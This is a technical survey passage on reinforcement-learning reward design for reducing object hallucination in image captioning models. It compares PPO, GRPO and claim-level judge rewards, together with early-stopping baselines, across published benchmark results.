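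Clipping limits the change in one round, but many rounds can still take the captioner far from its starting point. The KL penalty limits the total change. In the version of PPO common for language models, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes, software subtracts

β × log [π_θ(token) / π_ref(token)]

from the reward at every token. This also provides feedback throughout the caption, whereas the reward for its content arrives only at the end.

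### GRPO

The value model is usually about as large as the captioner, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which does without it. The captioner writes a group of captions for the same image, and their average reward serves as the expected reward. For a caption with reward R, the advantage of every token is

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

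GRPO uses the same clipped ratio as PPO but adds the KL penalty directly to the loss instead of the reward. For each token, it estimates the divergence as u − log u − 1, where u is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. This estimate is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 0.19 when the policy makes the token twice as likely as the reference model does.

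GRPO drops the value model, which reduces the number of large models in memory from three to two, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). However, it usually needs many more samples per prompt, such as the 64 used in *DeepSeekMath*. Recent captioning methods that use GRPO with a KL penalty include *VCap* (2026) and the method in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026).

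*DeepSeekMath* also fine-tuned a small language model on correct solutions to maths problems, written either by the original model or by the model as it stood at that point in training. Both kinds of solution worked about equally well at first, but training on the newer ones worked clearly better later, when the model had changed more. The same should hold for captions, because a captioner's errors also change during training.

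### The advantages of three captions

Suppose captions A, B and C of the invented photo form a group. A names four of the five real objects but also a clock and a car, which aren't in the photo. B names only two real objects, and C names four and nothing else.

If the reward is 1 minus CHAIR-i, the rewards are 0.67, 1 and 1. Their mean is 0.89 and their standard deviation is 0.157, so A's advantage is (0.67 − 0.89)/0.157, or −1.41. If the reward is F1, the rewards are 0.73, 0.57 and 0.89. The table also includes two alternatives.

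| Caption | 1 − CHAIR-i | F1 | F-beta with β = 0.5 | Precision and recall normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.41 | −0.01 | −1.04 | −0.71 |
| B | +0.71 | −1.22 | −0.31 | −0.71 |
| C | +0.71 | +1.23 | +1.35 | +1.41 |

Rewarding a low CHAIR-i reinforces B and C equally, so the captioner gets no extra reward for mentioning the bench and the bicycle. Rewarding F1 does favor mentioning them, but it has almost no effect on A, even though A invents a clock and a car, because A's F1 is close to the group's average. If the group had only A and B, their advantages would be +1 and −1, and training would make A more likely despite its two invented objects.

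An F-beta reward with β = 0.5 gives A the lowest score. The last column uses an approach from *BalCapRL* (2026), which points out that GRPO discards information when it adds rewards before normalising them, so captions with different strengths can get nearly the same total. For example, A's precision and recall add up to 1.47 and B's to 1.40. Normalising the rewards separately within the group before adding them penalises A for its inventions and B for its omissions.

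Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between rewards, so rewards of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.91 produce the same advantages as 0.67, 1 and 1. When the captions in a group are about equally good, a single mistake in the object list can therefore determine which of them training favours, as strongly as a real difference would. If all rewards are equal, the advantages are 0 and the group has no effect, much like the tied pairs that CHAIR-DPO discards.

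### MOCHa

In 2023, Ben-Kish and colleagues published an early attempt to reward accuracy and detail together. Their method, MOCHa, compares captions with human-written references, but not through CIDEr. The reward has three parts:

- **Fidelity:** a language model trained to compare sentences estimates the probability p that the caption contradicts a reference. The fidelity score is 1 − 2p, averaged over the references.
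- **Adequacy:** BERTScore measures how close the caption's words are in meaning to those of the references.
- **KL penalty:** this keeps the captioner close to its original version.

The reward weights fidelity by α and adequacy by 1 − α. In each round, the captioner writes 10 captions for each of 10 images. The method subtracts each image's average reward from the rewards of its captions, as GRPO later did, and updates the captioner with PPO.

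Ben-Kish and colleagues tested MOCHa on four captioners that write one short sentence per image. With α = 0.5, the share of hallucinated objects on OpenCHAIR fell by between 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points. CHAIR-s was already very low on COCO, and its drops, such as from 3.5 to 3.1 percent for BLIP-Large, are within the margin of error for separate samples. The results for BLIP-Large without each part of the reward are more informative:

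| Training | CIDEr | CHAIR-s (%) | Probability of a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138.4 | 3.5 | 0.244 |
| Full reward | 139.6 | 3.1 | 0.206 |
| No fidelity | 142.3 | 4.4 | 0.249 |
| No adequacy | 132.9 | 2.3 | 0.174 |
| No KL penalty | 98.9 | 1.9 | 0.135 |

Rewarding only similarity to the references again produced a higher CIDEr score and more hallucination. The captioner trained without the KL penalty had the lowest hallucination rate, but it also generated captions like "a painting of some items", which contain too little information to contradict anything.

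The weight α also controls caption length. BLIP-Large's captions averaged 20.4 words when the reward used only adequacy, 12.8 words at α = 0.5, and 9.7 words when the reward used only fidelity.

A detail that contradicts an accurate reference is wrong, but the fidelity score can miss invented details that no reference contradicts. If no reference mentions a clock, a caption that adds one may well pass. This matters more for long captions, which contain many details that short references leave out.

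### An F1 reward for long captions

Nguyen and colleagues brought this approach to detailed captions in August 2026. Their reward, the Object Consistency Score, is the F1 score of the objects a caption names. It needs a list of the objects in the image but no reference caption. In the main experiments, the list came from the dataset's annotations, but lists from an object detector gave most of the same benefit.

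They trained InstructBLIP with PPO, and built the policy, the reference model and the value model from one frozen copy of it. The policy adds a soft prompt of 20 trainable vectors, which the reference model omits. The value model replaces the word-prediction layer with a small trainable layer that outputs one number.

The trainable parts amount to about 0.01 percent of the captioner's weights. The F1 reward arrives when the caption is complete, and the KL penalty applies at every token. The penalty's weight λ changes during training to keep the divergence near a target of 0.05. Training took about a day on eight Nvidia A6000 GPUs. The captioner runs no measurably slower with the soft prompt than with a written one.

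The table shows the results on COCO, in percent. For the second row, Nguyen and colleagues manually wrote prompts that warn the captioner not to name absent objects.

| Captioner | CHAIR-i | CHAIR-s | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 25.8 | 59.1 | 71.3 |
| With hand-written prompts | 20.9 | 45.1 | 63.1 |
| With the trained soft prompt | 6.8 | 17.8 | 70.2 |

CHAIR-s fell from 59.1 to 17.8. The paper describes this as a 41 percent reduction, but it is a drop of 41 percentage points, or 70 percent in relative terms. The hand-written prompts lowered recall by 8 points and brought a much smaller improvement, so training does more than telling the captioner to be careful.

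Nguyen and colleagues used the CCEval benchmark on Visual Genome, where CHAIR-s fell from 72.0 to 43.0 percent and CHAIR-i from 22.3 to 15.6 percent. If they used CCEval's standard 100 images, the 29-point drop in CHAIR-s has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the improvement is clear. They also trained LLaVA on COCO, which lowered its CHAIR-s from 62.7 to 22.2 percent. They don't report recall for either experiment.

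### Why the reward has to include recall

Nguyen and colleagues also trained InstructBLIP with 1 minus CHAIR-i as the reward. All figures are percentages.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | CHAIR-s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.9 | 71.3 | 60.9 |
| 1 − CHAIR-i | 93.7 | 20.6 | 14.4 |
| F1 | 93.2 | 70.2 | 17.8 |

The untrained model's CHAIR-s is 60.9 percent here instead of 59.1, which matches its score with a slightly different prompt. The captioner rewarded for low CHAIR-i does better on CHAIR but mentions only a fifth of the objects in the image, while the one trained on F1 mentions 70 percent of them and is almost as precise.

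The size of the difference follows from the formulas. Suppose that a caption names n objects, of which TP are real, and that the image contains m objects in total. The captioner could name one more object, which has a probability p of being there. This raises the expected precision only if

p > TP / n,

which is the caption's current precision. A caption that is 93 percent precise therefore scores better without any object that is less than 93 percent certain. A caption with no mistakes can only lose by naming another object, unless that object is certain to be there.

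F1 equals 2 × TP / (n + m), so another object raises the expected F1 if

p > F1 / 2.

The captioner trained on F1 has an F1 of about 0.80. Naming an object raises the expected score if the object's chance of being in the image is more than half the F1, or 40 percent here, so an F1 reward can favour guesses that are wrong more often than right. The high precision in this experiment suggests that InstructBLIP had few such guesses to make about COCO's objects, but a captioner trained on rarer or smaller objects might have many. With F-beta, the threshold is F-beta / (1 + β²), which is 64 percent at β = 0.5 and a score of 0.8, so developers who care more about precision can choose a stricter reward by lowering β.

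### Adding similarity to reference captions

Where reference captions were available, Nguyen and colleagues added BERTScore, with a weight of 1, and METEOR, with a weight of 0.1, to the reward to measure similarity to the references. The captions became much more similar, with BERTScore rising from 86.9 to 92.4 and BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, from 1.5 to 6.6. CHAIR-i stayed almost the same, at 6.9 percent. Similarity rewards therefore don't have to increase hallucination if another part of the reward penalises it.

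It is less clear whether the captions also became better descriptions, since they may only have become shorter, like COCO's references. Nguyen and colleagues gave METEOR a low weight because the metric may favour short captions, but they don't report recall or caption length for this version.

### How far the result goes

Training with the F1 reward alone shortened the captions from 110 to 81 tokens on average. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the removal of invented and redundant details. The nearly unchanged recall supports this explanation, but only for COCO's 80 object categories, since recall covers nothing else. In their example of the lone skier, the original caption mentions a series of orange flags on the slope, which they do not mark as a hallucination. The new caption leaves out the flags along with the spectators and the chairlift. Flags are not a COCO category, so omitting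 them did not lower the reward.

Training may also have favoured short captions because Nguyen and colleagues discount later rewards by 1 percent per token. Seen from the first token, the reward at the end of an 81-token caption counts for 44 percent of its value, compared with 33 percent for a 110-token caption. They did not test the effect of this discount, and a developer who wants long captions could turn it off.

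Wrong colours, counts and relations do not affect the reward either. For a photo of zebras, the original caption describes a pair fighting, while the new one describes several, some standing on top of each other and others running around the field. At least one caption has the wrong number, but both get full credit for "zebra". Nguyen and colleagues suggest extending F1 to object-attribute pairs and relations, if software can extract them reliably.

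The COCO experiment also uses nearly the same measure for training and testing, so finding out how much of the improvement is real would require human evaluation or a test with a wider vocabulary.

Each reward was tested in only one training run, so the 3-point difference in CHAIR-s between them could be chance, but a 41-point drop is far too large to be. InstructBLIP and LLaVA, both from 2023, invented objects in about 60 percent of their captions. Newer captioners do so much less often, which leaves fewer invented objects for the same reward to remove.

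## Rewarding captions claim by claim

To reward correct colours, counts and relations as well as objects, a training method has to split each caption into claims and check them with a judge model. Methods differ in what the judge compares the claims with and in how they combine its judgements into a single reward. Both choices affect whether the captioner learns to describe images more accurately or just to make fewer claims.

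### One reward for accuracy and one for detail

FeedQuill, the method of Ye and colleagues, uses a judge only to prepare for reinforcement learning:

1. **Sample.** Captioning models write several captions for each image.
2. **Check.** A language model splits the captions into claims that make sense on their own. Several open vision-language models then say whether each claim is correct, and software combines their answers.
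3. **Rank.** Software builds two sets of caption pairs. In the first, the preferred caption has the larger share of correct claims. In the second, it is simply the one that makes more claims, whether or not they are true.
4. **Train.** Each set trains its own reward model, which starts as a copy of the captioner and outputs a score. PPO then trains the captioner to raise the sum of the two scores.

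The reward models learn from the same Bradley–Terry comparison that DPO uses. The second set is meant to offset the advantage that short captions have when only accuracy counts.

Ye and colleagues tested each reward separately, using the DeCapBench score, which combines claim-level precision and recall:

| Reward | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 25.6 |
| Share of correct claims | 25.2 | 26.2 |
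| Number of claims | 10.0 | 15.1 |
| Both | 34.5 | 37.7 |

Used alone, the count reward more than halved the smaller model's score, because nothing discouraged false claims. The accuracy reward alone barely helped. Together they added 10 points for the smaller model and 12 for the larger one, though some of that gain may come from padding, which DeCapBench rewards.

FeedQuill's pairs seem to teach the reward model something about accuracy. On held-out pairs from six other datasets, a reward model trained on FeedQuill's pairs chose the preferred response 55 to 93 percent of the time. Each reward model trained on one of those six datasets did no better than chance on at least one of the sets.

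The source of the captions used to train the reward models also mattered. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, using the captioner's own captions raised the DeCapBench score only to 26.3, compared with 34.8 for captions from other models and 37.7 for both kinds together. These results don't contradict the case for on-policy training, because the other models' captions train only the reward models. During PPO, the captioner still learns from captions it has just written.

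### Rewarding the questions a caption can answer

*CapRL* (2025) measures how useful a caption is to a reader who can't see the picture. A language model answers questions about the image from the caption alone, and the reward depends on its answers. If a question is about the colour of a jacket, the caption has to state the colour correctly. A 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL trained this way did about as well on Prism as a 72-billion-parameter model. Prism also has a model answer questions from captions, so it is close to the reward.

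A false claim costs nothing under this reward if no question depends on it, and a longer caption can answer more questions. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, show a training run in which the reward kept rising while the captions' correctness dropped markedly in the later stages. Their remedy is a second reward. For an image x and a caption y, let Q be a set of questions about the image and C the claims in the caption. Then

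R_comp = (questions in Q answered correctly from y) / |Q|

R_corr = (sum over the claims c in C of J(x, c)) / |C|

where J(x, c) is a judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how well the image supports the claim. The total is

R = α × R_comp + (1 − α) × R_corr, with α = 0.05.

Four vision-language models wrote the questions, about ten for each of 44,000 images. Software removed irrelevant questions and kept the set varied. Each training step uses five questions per image and at most five claims per caption. As training goes on, questions come up less often if nearly every caption answers them or none does, because they don't help distinguish one caption from another.

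With five questions and five claims, answering one more question raises the reward by 0.05 × 1/5 = 0.01, while a claim's score falling from 1 to 0 lowers it by 0.95 × 1/5 = 0.19. One false claim therefore changes the reward 19 times as much as one answered question. Tang and colleagues say α is low because hallucinations are rare. When all the captions in a GRPO group are about equally correct, training still favours those that answer more questions.

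The effects on hallucination were small. The table gives the average correctness of claims over nine sets of images, in percent.

| Captioner | Correctness |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 67.8 |
| CapRL-3B, trained from it | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 70.2 |
| CCCaption-2B, trained from it | 70.6 |

CapRL scored below its starting model on seven of the nine sets, while CCCaption scored above its starting model on six. Because the two started from different models, training one captioner with different rewards is a fairer test. Tang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-VL-2B and report results for charts (ChartQA) and images with text (OCRBench). "Answers" is the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly from the captions.

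| Reward | Charts: correctness | Charts: answers | Text: correctness | Text: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 71.0 | 82.3 | 50.2 |
| Questions only | 65.8 | 74.6 | 81.9 | 47.9 |
| Claims only | 68.1 | 71.6 | 83.6 | 40.5 |
| Both | 66.7 | 75.1 | 83.1 | 55.3 |

Rewarding captions only for helping answer questions made them slightly less correct on images with text but more correct on charts, so these results don't show that such a reward generally increases errors. Rewarding only correct claims was more clearly harmful. On images with text, the captions became more accurate but supported far fewer correct answers, which suggests they left out much of the text.

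Qwen3-VL-2B, the same model as the captioner before training, judged whether the claims were correct. The checks therefore take little compute, but such a judge is likely to accept many of the captioner's mistakes.

### Comparing each caption with a reference

During training, *ClaimDiff-RL* gives its judge a reference caption as well as the image:

1. The judge lists the differences between the caption and the reference, such as the number of chairs or the colour of an awning.
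2. It checks each difference against the image and decides whether the caption is right, the reference is right, both are, or neither is.
3. It gives every error a type and a severity. False statements have severity 3, missing or incomplete details 2, and problems of style 1.
4. Software converts the severities into weights and adds them up separately for the caption and the reference.

Because the image settles each difference, the captioner doesn't lose points for contradicting a reference that is wrong.

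Let D be the number of differences, E_c and E_r the total error weights of the caption and the reference, and w_max the largest weight. There are two versions of the reward:

relative reward = 1/2 − (E_c − E_r) / (2 × w_max × D)

actor-only reward = 1 − E_c / (w_max × D)

The default weights are 1, 1.25 and 1.6. Suppose the judge finds five differences. The caption makes one false statement (weight 1.6) and omits one detail (weight 1.25), so E_c = 1.6 + 1.25 = 2.85. The reference omits two details, so E_r = 2.5. The relative reward is 0.5 − 0.35/16, or 0.48. The actor-only reward, where "actor" means the captioner, is 1 − 2.85/8, or 0.64.

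Under the relative reward, a correct detail that the reference lacks counts as an error in the reference, so the captioner gains by adding it. The actor-only reward ignores the reference's errors and is more cautious. If the judge finds no differences, both rewards take a fixed neutral value, so that a caption too vague to compare with anything can't receive the highest reward.

The captioner, Qwen3-VL-32B, first went through supervised training on captions that Gemini-3-Pro-Preview had written for 2 million images. It then trained with GRPO on 10,000 of those images, with eight captions for each. The final model is the checkpoint from step 200, because performance got worse after that.

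### How severity weights change guessing

Suppose the reference mentions a detail that the captioner is unsure about. Leaving it out costs the weight of an omission, w₂. A guess that is right with probability p has an expected cost of (1 − p) × w₃, where w₃ is the weight of a false statement. Ignoring small changes in D, guessing pays if

p > 1 − w₂/w₃.

The table compares this threshold with the results of training using the relative reward. The last two columns are per-caption averages over 160 test images.

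| Weights for severity 1, 2 and 3 | Guessing pays above | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0% | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 22% | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 25% | 1.32 | 0.92 |

With equal weights, a wrong guess about a detail that the reference includes is penalized no more than leaving it out, so the captioner loses nothing by guessing. This setting produced the most hallucinations and the fewest omissions. For details that the reference leaves out, omission carries no penalty, so guessing raises the expected reward only if the guess has more than a 50 to 57 percent chance of being right.

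The strongest weights gave the fewest total errors, at 2.24 per caption, compared with 2.36 for the middle weights and 2.67 for equal weights. *ClaimDiff-RL* uses the middle weights by default because they did best on 3,000 validation images, where captions averaged 0.52 more errors than Gemini's. With the other two settings, captions averaged 0.86 and 0.92 more errors than Gemini's. A developer who cares mainly about false statements could reasonably choose the strongest weights.

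### Penalties for hedging

A captioner can also avoid false claims by hedging, for example by calling a jacket "possibly red" or "red or orange". The judge's instructions treat this as an error when the image is clear. Software also multiplies the reward by

exp(−0.1 × max(0, h − f)),

where h is the number of hedging phrases and f allows one for every 90 words. A caption of 270 words has three free hedges, so one with five keeps e^(−0.2), or 82 percent, of its reward.

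The penalty roughly halved hedging, from 1.75 to 0.89 phrases per 100 words. Hallucinations changed little, from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, as did omissions, from 0.76 to 0.80. The penalty uses a crude list of phrases that includes "around", so "a fence around the garden" may count as a hedge. Once a caption exceeds its allowed number of hedges, the penalty also applies to hedges that are justified because the image is unclear.

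### A single overall score rewards saying less

*ClaimDiff-RL* also tested whether splitting captions into claims helps by having the same judge give each caption one overall score from 0 to 10, while keeping the captioner, images and training procedure the same. Hallucinations fell quickly, but omissions rose and the captions became much shorter, especially when the judge had no reference caption. The captioner had raised its score partly by leaving out facts.

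The loss of detail also appears on Capability, a public captioning benchmark. The figures are F1 scores in percent, and the average covers nine categories.

| Training | Object count | Colour | Spatial relations | Text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 44.1 | 71.0 | 57.9 | 95.4 | 69.5 |
| Overall score, no reference | 31.1 | 67.8 | 55.6 | 91.5 | 65.8 |
| Overall score, with reference | 37.0 | 70.7 | 57.2 | 93.8 | 67.9 |
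| Actor-only reward | 45.6 | 72.1 | 59.0 | 93.0 | 69.3 |
| Relative reward | 49.8 | 71.7 | 64.2 | 95.4 | 71.5 |

The relative reward helped most with counts and spatial relations. In both categories the captioner overtook Gemini-3-Pro-Preview (48.5 and 62.8 percent), although Gemini had written its training captions. Gemini's overall average was still higher, at 75.7 percent.

The comparison depends partly on the wording of the instructions for the overall score. The judge was told to penalise hallucinations more than omissions, but not how much more, and different wording might have struck a better balance. A practical advantage of claim-level rewards is that the developer sets this balance with numbers and can change it.

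A more serious concern is that Gemini-3-Pro-Preview wrote the reference captions for training, gave the rewards, and judged the 160-image test. Training therefore doesn't discourage errors that Gemini misses, and the test doesn't count them. The comparison between rewards is more reliable, since the same judge scored all versions.

### Where errors cluster in long captions

All of these rewards treat a caption as an unordered list of claims. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* considers the order of the claims. Software first splits a detailed human-written caption into claims. For each claim, a language model decides whether the captioner's text supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it, and quotes the relevant words. Each sentence of the captioner's text then counts as supported, contradicted or generic. A generic sentence has no match in the human-written caption, so it may be filler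 or a correct detail that the human-written caption lacks.

The experiment compared the four quarters of captions by six models on 198 images. For every model, the share of contradicted sentences was higher in the middle half than in the first quarter, by an average of 10 percentage points. The difference ranged from 6.5 points for Qwen3-VL-8B to 21.6 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The share of generic sentences rose from 10 percent in the first quarter to 28 percent in the last.

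The last quarter of the captions had fewer contradicted sentences than the first quarter for three of the models and more for the other three. This differs somewhat from Zheng and colleagues' finding that hallucinated objects tend to appear late. A likely reason is that long captions often end with remarks such as "the overall atmosphere is calm and pleasant", which name no objects and contradict nothing. Rewarding more detail near the end could lead a model to replace this harmless filler with invented facts.

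The training method, called PAGER, adds up four terms:

- **Coverage:** the captioner gains for each reference claim its text supports and loses for each one it contradicts. Missing claims have no effect. Visual details count twice as much as the presence of an object.
- **Middle:** supported claims about details and interactions earn extra if they appear in the second or third quarter.
- **End:** the reward falls with the share of generic sentences in the last quarter.
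- **Length:** the reward falls once the text exceeds a limit, which is higher for images whose reference has more claims.

The table compares the results of GRPO training on Qwen3-VL-4B with those of a version of CapRL for the same model. Some of the percentages were calculated from the differences the paper reports. Caption length is for IIW-400, one of the two image datasets.

| Captioner | Contradicted, first quarter | Contradicted, middle half | Contradicted, last quarter | Tokens per caption |
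|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 32.6% | 42.2% | 29.8% | 257 |
| CapRL | 25.5% | 38.0% | 28.3% | 475 |
| PAGER | 31.8% | 35.4% | 23.5% | 412 |

PAGER reduced contradictions mainly where its reward was designed to reduce them. It also raised the share of supported sentences in the last quarter from 29 to 44 percent.

PAGER's captions are much longer, however. Across the whole caption, the share of contradicted sentences fell from about 37 to 32 percent. But if sentences are about equally long, a PAGER caption still has 40 to 60 percent more contradicted sentences than one from the original model, depending on the dataset. For CapRL the increase is 60 to 80 percent, although its share of contradicted sentences also fell. A reward for detail can thus make the average sentence more accurate while increasing the number of errors per caption.

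The separate terms for the middle and the end seem to matter. Without the middle term, the share of contradicted sentences rose to 42 percent in the second quarter of the caption and 41 percent in the third. A simpler reward that gave more weight to later claims reduced generic endings slightly more than PAGER did, but 29.1 percent of the sentences in the last quarter were contradicted, compared with 23.5 percent for PAGER.

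The judge in these experiments compares texts and has no access to the image. It therefore counts an invented detail as generic if the reference doesn't address it, and it can count a correct sentence as contradicted if the reference is wrong. A different language model, not used in training, confirmed the main comparison, but it would share this limitation.

### Whether the judge needs the image

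*VCap* gives its judge the image, a reference caption and the captioner's text. In one pass, the judge looks for omissions and contradictions, checks them against the image, and scores correctness, completeness and writing from 0 to 10. The reward is a weighted combination of the three scores.

A simple model shows how an incomplete reference can still expose errors. Suppose an image contains N facts, the reference mentions m of them, and the caption is wrong about k facts chosen at random. The probability that the reference covers none of these errors is

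[(N − m)/N] × [(N − m − 1)/(N − 1)] × …, with k factors.

If N is 100 and m is 30, a single error goes undetected 70 percent of the time, but five errors all go undetected only 16 percent of the time. A shorter reference makes the signal weaker, but a caption with fewer errors still has the better expected reward. *VCap* concludes that a captioner can become better than the references it trains on. The assumption that errors fall at random is optimistic, though, because small background details are easy to get wrong and references often leave them out.

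*VCap* trained Qwen3-VL-8B this way and, in separate runs, removed parts of the reward. For the second round, the first-round captioner wrote new references, and training restarted from the original model. CapMAS is another benchmark that scores accuracy and coverage separately. All figures are percentages.

| Training | CapMAS factuality | CapMAS coverage | DeCapBench precision | DeCapBench recall |
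|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 71.3 | 82.7 | 55.6 |
| First round | 81.5 | 74.0 | 87.8 | 58.8 |
| Without the correctness score | 76.0 | 73.3 | 87.0 | 58.6 |
| Without the reference caption | 76.3 | 70.2 | 85.8 | 53.2 |
| Without the image | 81.4 | 73.8 | 86.9 | 56.5 |
| Second round | 86.4 | 74.2 | 86.4 | 60.9 |

Hiding the image from the judge barely changed factuality, but hiding the reference removed the whole gain. Most of the benefit seems to come from comparing the caption with a good reference description. This makes the results of PAGER's text-only judge less surprising and fits the finding that Gemini reported fewer errors without a reference.

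The two measures of accuracy, factuality and precision, do not always improve together. Dropping the correctness score eliminated the gain in factuality but left most of the gain in precision. The second round raised factuality by 5 points and lowered precision by more than 1.

People also checked five models' captions of 500 images. They confirmed 494 false statements in VCap's captions, 442 in Seed 2.0 Pro's and 996 in GPT-5.4's. VCap's captions averaged 1,511 words, at least three times the average for any other model, so they had relatively few errors for their length. But people checked only statements that a judge had flagged while comparing the models' captions with each other, so they may have missed errors in details that only VCap mentions. The original Qwen3-VL-8B was not among the five models, so the check doesn't show how much training improved it.

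*Re3Cap* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) looks for errors in captions without needing a reference for each image. It searches a large captioned collection for images similar to the one being described, and separately for texts similar to the caption. Content that recurs only in the image search results suggests an omission, and content that recurs only in the text search results suggests a hallucination. The captioner uses these hints to rewrite its caption, and reinforcement learning then trains it to produce the better version from the image alone.

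On Qwen2-VL-7B, this raised F1 from 75.8 to 78.2 percent for objects and from 58.2 to 59.3 percent for attributes, compared with GRPO using the same reward. Accuracy on questions about relations rose from 38.7 to 44.2 percent. F1 reflects both hallucinations and omissions, so the effect on hallucination alone is unclear. The hints could also encourage some errors. If captions of similar kitchens all mention a table, the search will suggest a table even when the kitchen in the image doesn't have one.

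### The cost of judging

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every caption the model writes, so judging captions can make up a large part of the training cost.

| Method | Judge during training | Work for each caption |
|---|---|---|
| FeedQuill | two trained reward models | two scores |
| CCCaption | models with 2 and 3 billion parameters | up to 10 short checks |
| PAGER | Qwen3-8B, without the image | all reference claims, plus the sentences in the last quarter |
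| VCap | one vision-language model | one comparison with three scores |
| ClaimDiff-RL | Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | one detailed list of differences |

The total cost depends on the number of captions as well as the price of each check. Tang and colleagues trained for 20 passes over 44,000 images with five captions each, which makes 4.4 million captions and up to 44 million short checks. One pass over the 10,000 images in *ClaimDiff-RL*, with eight captions each, requires 80,000 judgments. If the first method needs all 44 million checks, using Gemini is cheaper as long as one of its judgments costs less than 550 checks by a small model.

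FeedQuill runs its claim checks once, before reinforcement learning starts. Its reward models then stay fixed while the captioner changes, so they may miss new kinds of errors. To reduce computation in a similar way, *ClaimDiff-RL* suggests training a smaller model to imitate the judge. It also proposes storing the analysis of each reference for reuse, and running the detailed comparison only when a check that needs less computation gives an uncertain result.

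## When fewer hallucinations mean fewer objects described

Fine-tuning can lower a captioner's hallucination score by making it better at identifying what is in the image, or by making it leave out more low-confidence objects, some of which are there. InstructBLIP is an extreme case of such omission, naming only a fifth of the objects after training on CHAIR-i alone. Most cases are harder to spot because the captions still look long and detailed.

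A developer can make the original captioner say less without any training by stopping it earlier, so a fine-tuned captioner should at least do better than that.

### Stopping the original captioner early

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* builds this baseline for LLaVA-1.5-7B by adding a constant b to the end marker's raw score at every step. This multiplies the end marker's probability relative to every other token's by e^b. Suppose that after a full stop the captioner gives the end marker a probability of 10 percent and the most likely token, "In", 40 percent. It would normally continue, but it stops if b is above log(0.4/0.1), or 1.39.

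Under greedy decoding, the bias doesn't change the words before the end, so it only shortens the original caption. Software can therefore generate each caption once, save the probabilities, and compute where any positive b would have ended it. Plotting the hallucination rate and recall for each b gives a curve.

Let H be a captioner's CHAIR-i, R the recall of the fine-tuned captioner, and S(R) the CHAIR-i of the original when it stops early enough to have that recall. Then

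raw improvement = H(original) − H(fine-tuned)

improvement at equal recall = S(R) − H(fine-tuned).

CHAIR-DPO lowers CHAIR-i from 14.4 to 3.9 percent, an improvement of 10.5 points. With early stopping, the original model reaches 6.3 percent at the same recall. Early stopping therefore reproduces 77 percent of the improvement, and CHAIR-DPO adds only the remaining 2.4 points.

Training data can affect when a captioner stops. Yue and colleagues removed the 20 percent of a training set that most discouraged the captioner from producing the end marker, and CHAIR-s fell by 24 percent in relative terms. When they removed the data that discouraged it least, the captioner's output nearly doubled in length, although the average length of the training data had hardly changed.

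### What four preference-trained captioners gained

The table shows results on 500 COCO images for four public models that started from LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last column is the original model's CHAIR-i when it stops at the same recall. CHAIR-i and recall are percentages.

| Captioner | CHAIR-i | Recall | Kinds of object per caption | Words | Original at same recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4 | 80.5 | 3.2 | 90 | – |
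| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 68.4 | 2.2 | 93 | 7.6 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 65.1 | 2.1 | 78 | 6.3 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 66.0 | 2.2 | 75 | 6.8 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 76.2 | 2.8 | 84 | 10.6 |

RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO beat early stopping. CSR beat it by 1.3 points on this image set, but that lead is uncertain. On another 500 COCO images, CSR's lead was 2.5 points, with a 95 percent interval above zero. HA-DPO showed no clear advantage on either set. On AMBER, early stopping reproduced 20 percent of RLAIF-V's improvement, 64 percent of CHAIR-DPO's and all of CSR's. A fifth model, POVID, kept its recall but improved CHAIR-i by only 0.7 points.

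Repetition explains part of the remaining advantage, because CHAIR-i is the share of all object mentions that are false, and repeating a real object lowers it. At equal recall, CHAIR-DPO's captions average 5.9 object mentions and the original model's shortened captions average 4.2. Multiplying these by CHAIR-i gives almost the same number of false mentions per caption, 0.23 for CHAIR-DPO and 0.26 for the original. Since both models cover the same share of the real objects, CHAIR-DPO's additional correct mentions must be repeats.

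Repeats don't affect CHAIR-s. At equal recall, RLAIF-V scored 14.8 percent against 22.4 for early stopping, CHAIR-DPO scored 14.0 against 18.6, and CSR scored 21.0 against 20.0. By this measure, RLAIF-V is clearly better than early stopping, CHAIR-DPO's lead is about as large as the margin of error for separate samples, and CSR has no lead.

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* also tests whether the trained captioners use the image to tell real objects from invented ones. It measures how much training changed the log-probability of each object word in captions written by the original model, first with the right image and then with a wrong one. With the right image, RLAIF-V's training lowered the log-probability of invented objects by 4.2 more than that of real ones. With the wrong image, the difference was only 0.9, so most of the preference for real objects depends on the image. For CHAIR-DPO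 the difference was 0.5 with either image, and for CSR it was 0.3 with the right image and 0.5 with the wrong one. Those two models seem to have learned mainly from the text which objects are likely to be wrong.

Tests with yes/no questions need a similar comparison. After training, RLAIF-V answered "yes" less often on POPE, and its accuracy on questions about random objects fell from 88.4 to 82.8 percent. For each of the four trained models, shifting the original model's answers towards "no" until the two had the same rate of "yes" answers gave an accuracy within 0.8 points of the trained model's.

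### Long captions that name fewer things

Comparing captioning models at equal caption length misses most of the loss in object coverage. RLAIF-V writes slightly more words than the original model but names a third fewer kinds of object. When the original model's captions are shortened to match the recall of each of the four trained models, the trained model's captions are 1.3 to 1.8 times as long.

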